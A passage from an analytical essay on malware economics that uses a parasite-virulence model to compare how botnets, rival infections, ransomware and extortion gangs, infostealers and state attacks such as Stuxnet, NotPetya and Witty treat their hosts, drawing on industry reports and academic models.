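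It is also unclear whether the people who ran Aisuru's floods were the ones who turned to proxies. On 2 January Krebs wrote that a different group seemed to operate Aisuru. Six days later he reported that XLab had found "definitive evidence" that the same people deployed both botnets, since both had come from a single server. A Brazilian man who admitted helping to market Aisuru in 2024 said that rivals had since taken it over. If he was telling the truth, the quieter business may have begun under new owners, without the old ones ever becoming more restrained.

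### The official response

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany moved against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) announced the seizure of internet domains and servers, put the botnets' combined size at more than 3 million devices, and attributed more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru alone. The operators had sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims.

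In April the authorities seized domains belonging to nearly 50 flood-for-hire services. On 20 May police in Ontario arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the criminal complaint also alleges that he ordered a "swatting" attack (a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home) on Brundage. Some victims of Kimwolf's floods lost more than a million dollars each.

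It is hard to tell how much the takedown achieved. Cloudflare stopped 130 floods of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, which was nearly over when the takedown happened. It stopped 805 in the second quarter and 251 in the third. Cloudflare links the third-quarter fall to the takedown, but the number had first risen sixfold. Other operators may have picked up the devices that the four botnets lost, though Cloudflare's counts cannot show that.

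Quiet uses of botnets, such as proxies, have not replaced flooding attacks, and smaller floods kept increasing. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million attacks on its network in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them stayed below 1 gigabit per second. Cloudflare lists Evooo1Bot among the newer botnets. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes how it turns network-edge devices such as routers into lasting proxies.

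### BADBOX 2.0 and malware from the factory

BADBOX 2.0 is much larger than the four botnets combined. When Google sued the botnet's alleged operators in July 2025, it counted more than 10 million infected devices, all running versions of Android without Google's security protections. The malware came pre-installed, and criminals used it mainly for advertising fraud. A month earlier, the FBI had warned that the botnet included projectors, picture frames and car entertainment systems as well as television boxes.

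When malware comes pre-installed, as on some television boxes that sell for $40 to $400, the victim pays for the host. But the operator cannot quickly replace a million boxes that break or are thrown away, because the supply depends on how many boxes people buy. This is close to the situation in which restraint is most profitable, where the operator has to earn as much as possible from each machine before losing it. The operators of BADBOX 2.0 did use their boxes lightly. However, a box that requested thousands of ads an hour would also make advertisers suspicious, so the operators may have been protecting the fraud rather than the host.

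Light use did not keep rivals away. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in January that Kimwolf's operators might have gained direct access to BADBOX 2.0, which was evidently still working six months after Google's lawsuit. With that access, they could have loaded their own malware onto the infected televisions and used them for traffic floods, no matter how careful the original operators had been.

### Two operators on one machine

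Biologists expect parasites that share a host to be more harmful, because each loses what it leaves for the others. The lifetime-income formula gives an even starker result for malware. Suppose that a rival uses a share y of a machine and that the owner reacts to the total load. An operator who uses a share x can then expect to earn

Rx / (k + a(x + y)²),

where R, k and a mean the same as in the formula for a single operator. This income peaks at

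x = √(k/a + y²),

which is always greater than y. Each operator therefore wants to use the machine harder than the other does, and neither has a reason to stop until the machine has nothing left to give.

With k = 0.01 and a = 0.04, an operator alone on a machine does best by using half its capacity, which earns 25R over the machine's life. If two operators each take half, the machine lasts only 20 days and each earns 10R. Each would earn 12.5R if both took a quarter, but either could then raise its own income to about 15R by taking more than half. When both are taking half, an operator who removes the other earns the full 25R and halves the total load on the host.

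In this example, evicting rival malware benefits both the operator and the host. The operator's gain may explain why a criminal would clean up someone else's computer. An operator who patches the security hole that malware used, as some probably did with the one Blaster exploited, also keeps the next rival out.

### Malware that removes malware

Somebody wrote a program called Reaper in the early 1970s to remove Creeper, possibly the first computer worm. Crandall and colleagues list many later cases of one program attacking another. Code Green attacked Code Red, and Welchia attacked Blaster. One version of Gaobot entered machines through the same flaw as Sasser and then disabled Sasser. A worm called Dabber got in through a mistake in Sasser's code.

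Malware can also help other malware spread. Worms that copied themselves as program files often carried three or four viruses that had attached themselves to the worm's file. The Chernobyl virus became important largely because email worms spread it. An infection can therefore do more harm than either author intended, even when the two aren't rivals.

Crandall and colleagues found competition between infections in their honeypot data but no sign that infections helped each other, although their test would probably have picked up a strong effect. The data cannot show evictions from individual machines, because the researchers grouped addresses into 1,453 sites of 65,536 addresses each to have enough infections to compare. They suggest that the infections were really competing for the patience of the people in charge.

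The best-known feud was between Zeus and SpyEye, two programs that criminals bought to steal online-banking passwords. Zeus dominated the market when SpyEye appeared around the end of 2009. SpyEye's seller soon offered a feature that removed Zeus from an infected machine. In late 2010 Zeus's creator reportedly gave his code to SpyEye's creator, which ended the feud.

*Increasing Chances of Survival for Malware Using Theory of Natural Selection* (Yıldızlı, 2011) discusses the rivalry between Zeus and SpyEye as an example of a "grim trigger", a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates until the other player betrays them and then never cooperates again. The strategy doesn't fit very well, because SpyEye's seller attacked Zeus almost from the start, so there was little cooperation to betray, and the two malware authors made a deal within about a year. The rivalry looks more like a newcomer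 trying to win customers from the market leader.

The feud did little for the computers' owners. After SpyEye removed Zeus from a computer, a thief could still read its owner's banking passwords. A thief without a rival can wait for a larger balance, but has no reason to leave money for the victim's sake, and the first theft will probably alert the victim anyway. Password theft also takes so little processor time that removing a rival barely speeds up the computer.

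### When eviction restores restraint

Evicting rival malware makes an operator gentler with its hosts only if the operator would have spared them in the absence of rivals. Kimwolf's operators could replace 2 million devices in days, so they would have had no reason to spare those devices even without competition.

The operator must also be able to keep rivals off infected devices. Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad competed for the same vulnerable devices. After Synthient disclosed Kimwolf's method of spreading in January 2026, several other botnets copied it. A reader who claimed to run Mossad commented under Krebs's report of the arrest that Kimwolf had kept uninstalling his malware. Anyone could have written the comment, but the complaint is plausible.

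If rivals take over 3% of machines a day, k in the worked example rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and full use becomes best even for an operator who is alone on a machine. The threat of eviction can therefore be as bad for the host as being shared by several operators. An operator who removes a rival but leaves the security hole open gets only a short period of sole use.

An operator who removes competing malware from a machine may still sell access to several buyers, which recreates the problem of coinfection, as pay-per-install does. Kimwolf's operators, for example, put software from several proxy services on their devices.

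Selling access can even let competitors in. IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy service, sold strangers the use of home internet connections, and Kimwolf spread through those connections to other devices in the same homes. In December 2025 Brundage warned IPIDEA and ten other proxy providers about the weakness, and IPIDEA fixed it. This protected the hosts, though the company may have acted because it knew Brundage was about to publish.

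There is good evidence that malware often removes other malware, but much less that the remaining malware then uses the machine more gently. Showing this would require measuring the load on the same machines before and after a removal.

### Harm to others from healthy hosts

A machine that stays infected longer can also do more harm to other people. In the worked example, a machine run at half capacity does a quarter more work over its life than one run at full capacity. If the harm to others is proportional to the work, such as sending spam or relaying fraud, the careful operator does a quarter more harm with each machine.

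The damage from a proxy depends on what its customers do with it. Kimwolf installed software from a company that promised to help app makers earn money "ethically". When Synthient connected to the network behind that software, it saw many attempts to use stolen passwords to break into email accounts and popular websites. Riley Kilmer, whose company Spur tracks proxy networks, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that a customer can also choose a proxy inside a particular company and use it as a foothold in that company's network. The owner of the infected device might notice nothing in either case.

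An operator has a reason to prevent its devices from harming others if that harm leads investigators to the botnet, but those investigators usually go after the control servers. Kimwolf flooded Defense Department addresses with traffic, which brought in the department's investigators, who could shut down the whole business at once. Using each device more gently would have done little to protect the operators, because the danger came from what the devices did to others.

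### The operators nobody remembers

The quiet proxy service 911 S5 lasted eight years, while Aisuru lasted about 19 months. This is weak evidence that staying quiet helps a botnet last, because two botnets are a very small sample and they differed in much more than how they treated their hosts. The end of 911 S5 also had little to do with the owners of its machines. It closed in 2022, a week after Krebs published an investigation of it, and its operators said that a hacker had destroyed its records. Brundage and Kilmer believe that IPIDEA is its second or third reincarnation, so the people behind it may have stayed in business mainly by changing names.

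Survivorship bias makes such comparisons even less reliable. If 500 careful operators each had an even chance of being put out of business every year, however they treated their hosts, about 31 would be left after four years. The same number would be left from 500 reckless operators facing the same odds. Someone who studied only the careful survivors might easily credit their care for their long survival.

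Records of real botnets are biased both for and against quiet ones. Quiet botnets that failed in their first month rarely get a name, and neither do loud ones whose operators made their money quickly and stopped. Very quiet botnets that are still running may be missing from the records, which would make quiet operators look less successful than they are.

The mining study avoids part of this problem because Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil started from malware samples rather than famous botnets, so their data include 2,013 campaigns that mined fewer than 100 coins each. But they did not record how much processor time each campaign used, so they could not compare failed and successful campaigns that used little of it, or compare either group with campaigns that ran their hosts at full power.

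## Ransomware: when harming the host is the source of income

Ransomware is the strongest counterexample to the claim that profit makes malware less harmful to its host. It encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attacker then offers to sell. A proxy botnet or any other quiet business can lose its income by harming the host, but ransomware earns money only because victims pay to end the harm.

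### What made ransoms worth demanding

Ransomware is older than the botnet. In 1989 the biologist Joseph Popp mailed thousands of floppy disks that locked recipients' computers and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post-office box in Panama. Anyone who collects money by mail has to go to a known address, and banks can trace or reverse a transfer. Bitcoin appeared in 2009 and let a victim in any country send a large sum directly to a stranger. CryptoLocker began to spread in 2013, and its operators demanded about $300 from home users in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers.

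The encryption is hard to undo. Akira, the ransomware that Google's incident-response company Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, is typical. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Akira encrypts files with a fast cipher, then encrypts the cipher's keys with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key can decrypt those keys, and the criminals never put it on the victim's machine.

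Attackers then moved from home users to organisations, which lose far more when their computers stop working. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Recovery cost them a mean of $1.7 million and a median of $375,000, not counting any ransom. The median ransom demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue below $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. An extortionist can charge according to what the owner stands to lose, whereas a spammer earns about the same from a hospital's computer as from a student's.

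### One large payment against many small ones

Let P be the ransom, q the chance that the victim pays it and C the cost of the attack. An attacker who controls N machines can expect qP − C from a ransom. If quiet use would earn L from each machine over its life, the ransom is the better choice when

qP − C > N·L.

In the earlier worked example, a machine that earned two cents a day at full use could bring in at most 50 cents before its owner cleaned it. At that rate, quiet use of a company's 1,000 computers would earn at most $500. A ransom demand with a 20% chance of a $400,000 payment is worth $80,000 on average, so quiet use would be more profitable only if the ransom attack cost more than $79,500. If the attack cost nothing, it would match the income from quiet use even if only one victim in 800 paid.

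Those values of q and P are close to recent figures from companies that had already suffered a serious attack and sought help. Many intrusions fail earlier and earn nothing, so the chance of payment per attempt is lower. But the gap is so wide that even a large error would not close it. Even a home computer whose owner has a one-in-600 chance of paying $300 is worth an average of 50 cents to an extortionist, as much as it is worth to the quiet operator.

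### Quiet entry, then an open demand

A ransomware attack starts much like any other intrusion. The attackers enter through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw, then move from machine to machine, copy valuable data and look for backups. At this stage they need stealth as much as a botnet operator does, so they mostly use ordinary administrative tools, which are less likely than malware to raise an alarm. Then they encrypt as much as they can at once and leave a ransom note.

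Attackers could earn money from the machines while they wait to demand a ransom, but it would hardly be worth the risk. If defenders have a 2% chance of finding them each day, each day of waiting costs 2% of the expected ransom of $80,000, or $1,600, while using 1,000 machines at half capacity would bring in $10. Waiting makes sense only if it raises the expected ransom by more than about 2% a day, which destroying backups can do. If five days of this work raises the chance of payment from 10% to 20%, and the attackers have about a 90% chance of staying hidden that long, their overall chance of being paid rises to about 18%.

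Mandiant found that ransomware operators now systematically attack backups, login systems and the systems that run virtual machines, so that victims cannot recover without paying. The median dwell time (the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery) in 2025 was nine days for ransomware, 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage. No ransomware intrusion in the data lasted more than a year, while 7% of other intrusions did.

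In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, after a median of five days. When the victim's own staff discovered it, the median was 12 days. This median is longer because the quickest attackers announce themselves before staff can find them, which leaves staff to discover the slower ones.

Even in the second phase, the attackers spare part of the host. Akira skips program and system files, presumably so that the computer still runs and the victim can read the ransom note. It also deletes the copies that Windows keeps for restoring lost files. The attackers need a victim who can pay and can't recover the files without them, which gives them much less reason to protect the host than a proxy operator has.

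### How much victims pay

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* notes that the total will probably reach $900 million as the company identifies more payments. The 2024 total grew from $813 million to $892 million in the same way. By comparison, the Monero-mining campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study earned a total of about $58 million over 12 years.

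The share of victims who pay depends on who counts as a victim. The table compares Chainalysis's estimates with Sophos's survey and the cases in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) by Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims.

| Source | Period | Victims counted | Share who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Victims of claimed attacks | 28% | Nearly $60,000 |
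| Coveware | July–Sept 2026 | Its own clients | Just over 20% | $400,000 |
| Sophos | Early 2025 to early 2026 | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% | $769,000 |

Sophos's 48% is closer to the other figures than it looks, because it counts only victims whose data was encrypted. That happened in 56% of the attacks in its survey, so about 27% of everyone attacked paid. A survey by the security company Proofpoint is harder to reconcile with the rest, with a worldwide payment rate of 54% according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). At the low end, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites a rate below 21% in the cases that another response firm, GuidePoint, negotiated in the third quarter of 2026.

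Most of these sources agree that a smaller share of victims now pays. Chainalysis's estimates, which Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists by year, show the share falling from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and then to 28%. Total payments barely changed, because claimed attacks rose by half in 2025 and the median payment rose by 368%. Ransomware therefore remained profitable even though a smaller share of victims paid.

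### Theft without encryption

Many extortionists now steal data and threaten to publish it, whether or not they also encrypt the victim's files. The group Cl0p made theft-only extortion a large business in 2021. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of the victims in Cl0p's first such campaign paid, which probably earned the group tens of millions of dollars.

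Estimates of how common this is vary widely. In Sophos's survey, 40% of attacks only encrypted data, 16% encrypted and stole it, and 2% were extortion without encryption. Defenders stopped most of the rest. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, 13% involved ransomware and another 10% theft-only extortion. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) draws on Coveware's cases. In the second quarter of 2026, 76% of those cases involved data theft, and only 42% involved encryption or other disruption. Sophos may have missed some theft-only cases because its survey asked about "ransomware", a word many victims would not use for theft alone.

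Theft-only extortion is clearly less virulent than encryption if virulence is measured by stopped machines. A factory can keep producing while its managers decide how to respond to a threat to publish its files. But virulence here also includes harm to the people who depend on the machine, and for them the comparison is less clear, because nobody can make published medical records secret again, whereas a key or a backup can restore encrypted files. Much of the harm also falls on patients, clients and employees, who have no say in whether the company pays.

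Attackers moved from encrypting data to only stealing it for practical reasons that had little to do with sparing the host. Encryption takes work and processor time and can trigger alarms, while copying files looks like normal traffic and makes the victim's backups irrelevant. Attackers could easily return to encryption, because theft alone is losing its value. Only 15% of theft-only victims among Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 19% of all its clients. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports that Coveware expects more encryption as a result. Sophos's surveys may already show the start of this, with the share of attacks that encrypted data rising from 50% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. Attackers who do more damage because theft earns too little are unlike a parasite under selection to keep its host alive.

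### Why extortionists keep some promises

An extortionist who has been paid gains nothing more from that victim by handing over a working key. The reason to do so lies with later victims, who will pay only if they expect to get their files back. Suppose that cheating one victim lowers the chance of payment by d for each of the next n victims. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if

n·d·P > the cost of keeping it.

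If a gang expects 50 future victims (n) and demands $400,000 from each, cheating that makes each victim one percentage point less likely to pay (d) would cost it $200,000, far more than providing a working key. But cheating costs nothing in future ransoms if the gang is about to close, because n is zero, or if nobody can discover the cheating, because d is zero. In the case of NotPetya, which posed as ransomware in 2017, victims had no way to recover their files, and people soon learned that paying was useless.

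This explains why criminals keep promises to decrypt files more reliably than promises to delete them. A victim can test a key at once but can never confirm that a thief has destroyed every copy of a file. In February 2024, police in Britain, the United States and other countries seized the servers of LockBit, then a leading ransomware group, and found data that victims had paid the group to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that many advisers had recommended paying because they thought LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

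Decryption is not fully reliable either. Another edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* cites a survey in which only 10% of organisations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data. Veeam sells backup software, so it benefits if customers distrust criminals' keys, but SC Media also mentions decryption tools that failed because of coding errors.

Reputation is probably becoming a weaker restraint. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 117 ransomware brands claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of them for the first time. The ten largest accounted for 49% of claimed victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. One newcomer, Orova, listed 35 victims in August and two in September. A brand that lasts two months has little reason to protect its name, and when it cheats, its competitors also lose some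 trust.

### Colonial Pipeline and DarkSide

Attacks on some targets endanger the whole ransomware trade because they provoke governments to respond. On 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline, whose line carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a business computer. The attackers had entered eight days earlier through an old remote-access account. There was no sign that they had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline, but the company shut it down as a precaution and began restarting it five days later. Drivers queued for petrol, and many filling stations in the Southeast ran dry. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, for a decryption tool that was so slow that the company also relied on its backups.

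The ransomware came from DarkSide, a group that supplied its program to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms with it. DarkSide already had a rule against attacking hospitals, schools and governments. On 10 May it published a statement: "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." It promised to check each company that its affiliates wanted to encrypt, to avoid such problems in future.

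Within a week DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost access to its servers and some of its money, and that it was closing because of pressure from the United States. Two large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware. In June the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins Colonial had paid, then worth about $2.3 million.

DarkSide's statement was self-serving, but its reasoning is plausible. One affiliate's attack on Colonial earned a single ransom and put everyone else in the group out of business. The affiliate received most of the gain but bore only part of the loss, much like an operator who overuses a machine that others have also infected. The group promised to approve targets itself, which might prevent this.

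The losses were also temporary. In July 2021 a group called BlackMatter appeared, with code much like DarkSide's and a list of forbidden targets that included pipelines. In September it attacked an Iowa grain cooperative. When the cooperative protested that it was critical infrastructure, BlackMatter replied that the business was too small to count. Mandiant tracks one group of attackers that once used DarkSide's program, later used LockBit's, and now probably uses Qilin's, the brand that listed the most victims in 2025. Attackers who can switch brands have less to lose when one brand attracts the police.

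### Whether gangs spared hospitals

A week after the Colonial attack, a group called Conti encrypted computers across Ireland's public health service. It soon handed over the decryption key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data. After an affiliate of LockBit attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free key and said it had expelled the affiliate. These episodes suggest that the groups saw some disadvantage in harming hospitals, although this did not prevent either attack.

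The group ALPHV, also called BlackCat, instead relaxed its rules after the FBI seized some of its websites in December 2023. Its administrator told affiliates that they could now attack hospitals. US agencies later reported that healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the group had listed since then. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system, and its parent company paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept the affiliate's share and closed the group. Criminals still had the stolen data, and another group demanded a second ransom for it.

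Police pressure had left ALPHV little time left to operate, so it had no reason to protect hospitals or its affiliate, or to keep its promise to the victim. The threat of police action can encourage restraint, but a gang that expects to be shut down anyway may abandon that restraint, just as a botnet operator would if they expected to lose the whole network.

More recent figures give little sign that criminals spare hospitals. Healthcare accounted for 14.1% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026 and 11.9% of all intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a significant increase in claimed attacks on healthcare. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) found an 11% rise in attacks on industrial organisations, which include the kind of infrastructure DarkSide had promised to consider more carefully.

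Claimed attacks are an imperfect measure, because gangs mainly list victims who refuse to pay, so the lists grow when fewer victims pay. "Healthcare" also includes clinics and suppliers whose failure would endanger nobody, and nobody knows how many hospitals criminals could have attacked but left alone. Still, healthcare organisations in Sophos's survey paid slightly less often than average, at 45%, so gangs would lose little income by avoiding hospitals if they thought attacking them brought much extra danger from governments. Their continued attacks suggest that the restraint DarkSide announced is weak, and that individual attackers break it when they find an easy way in. Veeam cites research that found mortality 35–41% higher at hospitals during ransomware attacks.

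### Malware that takes passwords and leaves

Credential stealers, also called infostealers, collect saved passwords and browser cookies and send them to the thief. Some run once, finish within minutes, and delete themselves. Like quiet botnets, they leave the computer working as well as before. But nearly all the income comes at once, as with ransomware, so the thief has little use for a host that stays healthy.

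Staying longer can even reduce the value of what the thief has already taken. Suppose one machine's passwords will sell for $10, and another day on the machine would add two cents' worth of new ones. If each day also brings a 1% chance that the owner finds the malware and changes every password before the sale, waiting another day loses ten cents on average and adds only two, so the thief should leave. The machine suffers little harm as a side effect of the short visit.

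Credential stealers made up 9% of the malware families that Mandiant saw in its 2025 investigations, up from 5% in 2024. The harm often comes later, when other criminals buy the stolen passwords and use them to enter company networks. Compromised credentials, from infostealers or elsewhere, were the technical cause of 23% of the ransomware attacks in Sophos's survey.

Criminals sell working access to computers as well as passwords. In 30% of the ransomware cases where Mandiant could identify the way in, the attackers used access that an earlier intruder had gained, twice the share in 2024. The first intruder sometimes passed on access within 30 seconds. A quiet infection on an office computer may therefore do little harm only until its operator finds a buyer who will encrypt the whole network.

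### Whether quiet persistence is the dominant strategy

The example of the company with 1,000 computers is enough to refute the claim that restraint is a dominant strategy in the strict, game-theory sense. If there is even a small chance that its managers will pay to get their files back, an attacker who wants money does better by locking the files than by sparing the machines. Competition from rivals and the ease of replacing lost machines were already reasons to doubt the claim, but ransomware refutes it even for an attacker who has no rivals on the network and cannot easily find another network.

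Ransomware is not always the most profitable choice either. If it locks a $40 television box, the owner can throw the box away, and nothing on it is worth a ransom, so an operator earns more by relaying traffic through it for years. Quiet persistence is best when continued use of a machine earns more than either its owner would pay to get it back or a thief could take in one visit. Even then, the operator has reason to limit that use only if heavier use would shorten the infection enough to reduce total earnings.

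Quiet persistence may well be dominant in the everyday sense, if one counts machines. BADBOX 2.0 alone had more than 10 million devices, while ransomware gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one ransomware victim can own thousands of computers. A majority made up of infected televisions is also weak evidence of what a criminal would do inside a hospital's network.

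## Spies, saboteurs and the timing of harm

Malware can be quiet for reasons other than profit. Government spies do not want money from the machines they infect, yet they are among the quietest intruders, and in Mandiant's data they stayed hidden far longer than ransomware gangs. Some malware from attackers who do not want money is loud, though. These attackers may do nothing with their access for years, or destroy every machine within an hour.

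### Volt Typhoon: access without income

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. China denies this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint warning from agencies in five countries, reports that the group broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

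The group made no money from this, and the US agencies thought its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying either. They concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining access now in order to disrupt equipment later, for instance during a war.

One victim was the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the intruders wanted operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help them plan a later attack. They were not trying to cause an immediate blackout.

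The campaign continued after it became public. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* describes findings by Dragos, an industrial security company, that the group kept attacking utilities through 2025 and that some of its intrusions may never be discovered. Dragos (2026) also found attackers of industrial systems moving from reconnaissance to disruption, though the company sells protection against both.

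Volt Typhoon's virulence has been close to zero so far. Its members have the same reason to avoid harming their hosts as the owner of a proxy botnet. But if the agencies are right, they are doing so to keep the option of breaking the machines later.

### Stuxnet: damage in secret

Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, stayed hidden while it did its damage. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, describe how it sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, which wore them out without destroying them at once. Meanwhile the control panel showed nothing unusual. The worm escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

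Stuxnet had an advantage in doing its damage slowly rather than all at once, because engineers who do not suspect an attack will look for mechanical faults. It was built to attack one kind of control software, so it was destructive to the few machines its makers cared about but did little harm to most of the ordinary computers that carried it.

Stuxnet's makers also had to choose between hiding and spreading. *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) recounts that the makers worried about Stuxnet's limited reach and released a second version that was riskier and spread faster. Stuxnet later spread beyond its target area, and defenders found it. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by about six months.

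### NotPetya and other wipers

A wiper is malware that destroys data and offers no way to recover it. In 2012 Iran used one against the oil company Saudi Aramco, infecting 30,000 workstations. The company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev infer from mistakes in the program that its programmers were in a hurry, presumably because Iran wanted to show that it would respond to Stuxnet. Once an attack begins, an attacker who wants it noticed has no reason to hide it.

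NotPetya did far more damage. Hackers released it in June 2017 through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments say the hackers were from Russian military intelligence. They had planted a back door in the program's updates more than two months earlier, so this attack too began quietly. NotPetya then spread through company networks by itself. It typically waited between ten minutes and an hour before restarting each machine and making its files unreadable, which gave it time to reach others. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, much of it outside Ukraine.

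The attackers could have used the same back door to spy on Ukrainian businesses for years, but they gave it up for one day of destruction. In February 2022, wipers struck Ukrainian organisations hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, and another wiper disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began. A war plan determined when these 2022 attacks happened, regardless of the condition of the hosts.

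### Witty, a worm that damaged hosts as it spread

The trade-off model predicts that a parasite loses chances to spread by killing its host quickly. The Witty worm of March 2004 is a rare test of how much this affects worms, because it damaged its hosts from the start and had no evident way of earning money from them. It attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, one day after the company announced the flaw it exploited.

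Kumar, Paxson and Weaver worked out the worm's behaviour from its code in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005). Each copy sent itself to 20,000 random addresses, tried to overwrite a random block of data on a disk, and started again. It picked the disk at random from eight possibilities, so about seven in eight attempts would have failed on a machine with only one disk.

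Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, measured the outbreak by recording traffic sent to a large block of unused addresses. The worm had 110 hosts within ten seconds, so its author must have prepared a list of victims or already controlled some machines. After 45 minutes it had infected almost every vulnerable machine, about 12,000 in all. Half of them had gone silent within 12 hours. Administrators had cleaned some and blocked the traffic of others, but Shannon and Moore think most of the silent ones had crashed from the damage the worm did.

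The damage barely slowed the worm because it built up slowly compared with the rate of infection. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one packet in 358,000 could reach a victim. The average host sent 357 packets a second, so early in the outbreak it infected another machine about every 17 minutes. A host with one disk lost 65 kilobytes about every seven and a half minutes, a tiny part of its data. The epidemic would have died out only if hosts had failed within about 17 minutes on average. Slow hosts took much longer to infect others, but they also lost data more slowly, because the worm wrote to disk after a set number of packets rather than a set time.

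The count of 12,000 may be too low. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the antivirus company F-Secure's blog, points out that the worm wrecked many machines almost instantly, before they could send enough traffic for anyone to notice. Those machines did little to spread the worm. A programming mistake also limited its spread. Kumar and colleagues found that the worm's random-number generator could never produce about 10% of internet addresses, so it could not reach roughly one vulnerable machine in ten.

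At the time, the security company Lurhq predicted in an analysis quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* that the Witty worm would eventually die out along with the machines it infected. That would be a disaster for someone who rents out bots, but not for an author who wanted the machines destroyed. Witty is only one case, and it had a head start and a small population to infect, but it shows that a fast enough worm can harm its hosts immediately and still reach nearly every vulnerable machine.

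### A worm that waits before it kills

Witty's author could have programmed it to spread first and do all the damage later. Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman (2010), in *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, calculated when an attacker should do this. Gast, Gaujal and Le Boudec (2010), in *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes*, worked through a numerical example of the same problem.

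The model divides machines into four groups. S is the share that are susceptible, I the share infected, R the share that patches have made immune, and D the share that the worm has killed. They change over time as follows:

dS/dt = −βIS − qS

dI/dt = βIS − bI − vI

dR/dt = qS + bI

dD/dt = vI

Here β measures how fast infected machines infect susceptible ones, q is the rate at which owners patch susceptible machines, and b is the rate at which they clean infected ones. The attacker controls only v, the rate at which the worm kills its hosts, and can set it anywhere between zero and a maximum. The aim is to make

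D(T) + (1/T) ∫ I(t)² dt

as large as possible by a fixed end date, T. The first term counts the machines that are dead at the end. The second, added up from time 0 to T, rewards the attacker for having many live infected machines at once, since these can spy on traffic or disrupt it.

Gast and colleagues set β at 0.6, q and b at 0.1, the maximum killing rate at 1 and T at 10. With these values, the best policy is to kill no machines until time 4.9 and then kill at the maximum rate until the end. This policy does over 20% more damage than the best constant killing rate.

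The policy takes this form because it depends on whether an infected machine is worth more to the attacker alive or dead. A dead machine adds one unit to the final count, while a live one can infect others, which can infect more, and the worm may still kill it later. The worm should not kill at all when a live machine is worth more than one unit, and should kill as fast as it can when a live machine is worth less. An intermediate rate is never better, because the gain or loss from killing is proportional to the rate.

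A live machine is worth nothing at the end date because there is no time left to use it, so the policy must end with killing. Khouzani and colleagues proved that whenever killing and waiting are equally valuable, the advantage of killing is increasing. Once killing becomes the better choice, it stays better, so the policy switches at most once. The switch may come at time zero, in which case the best worm kills from the start, as Witty did.

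### Whether the attacker needs a deadline

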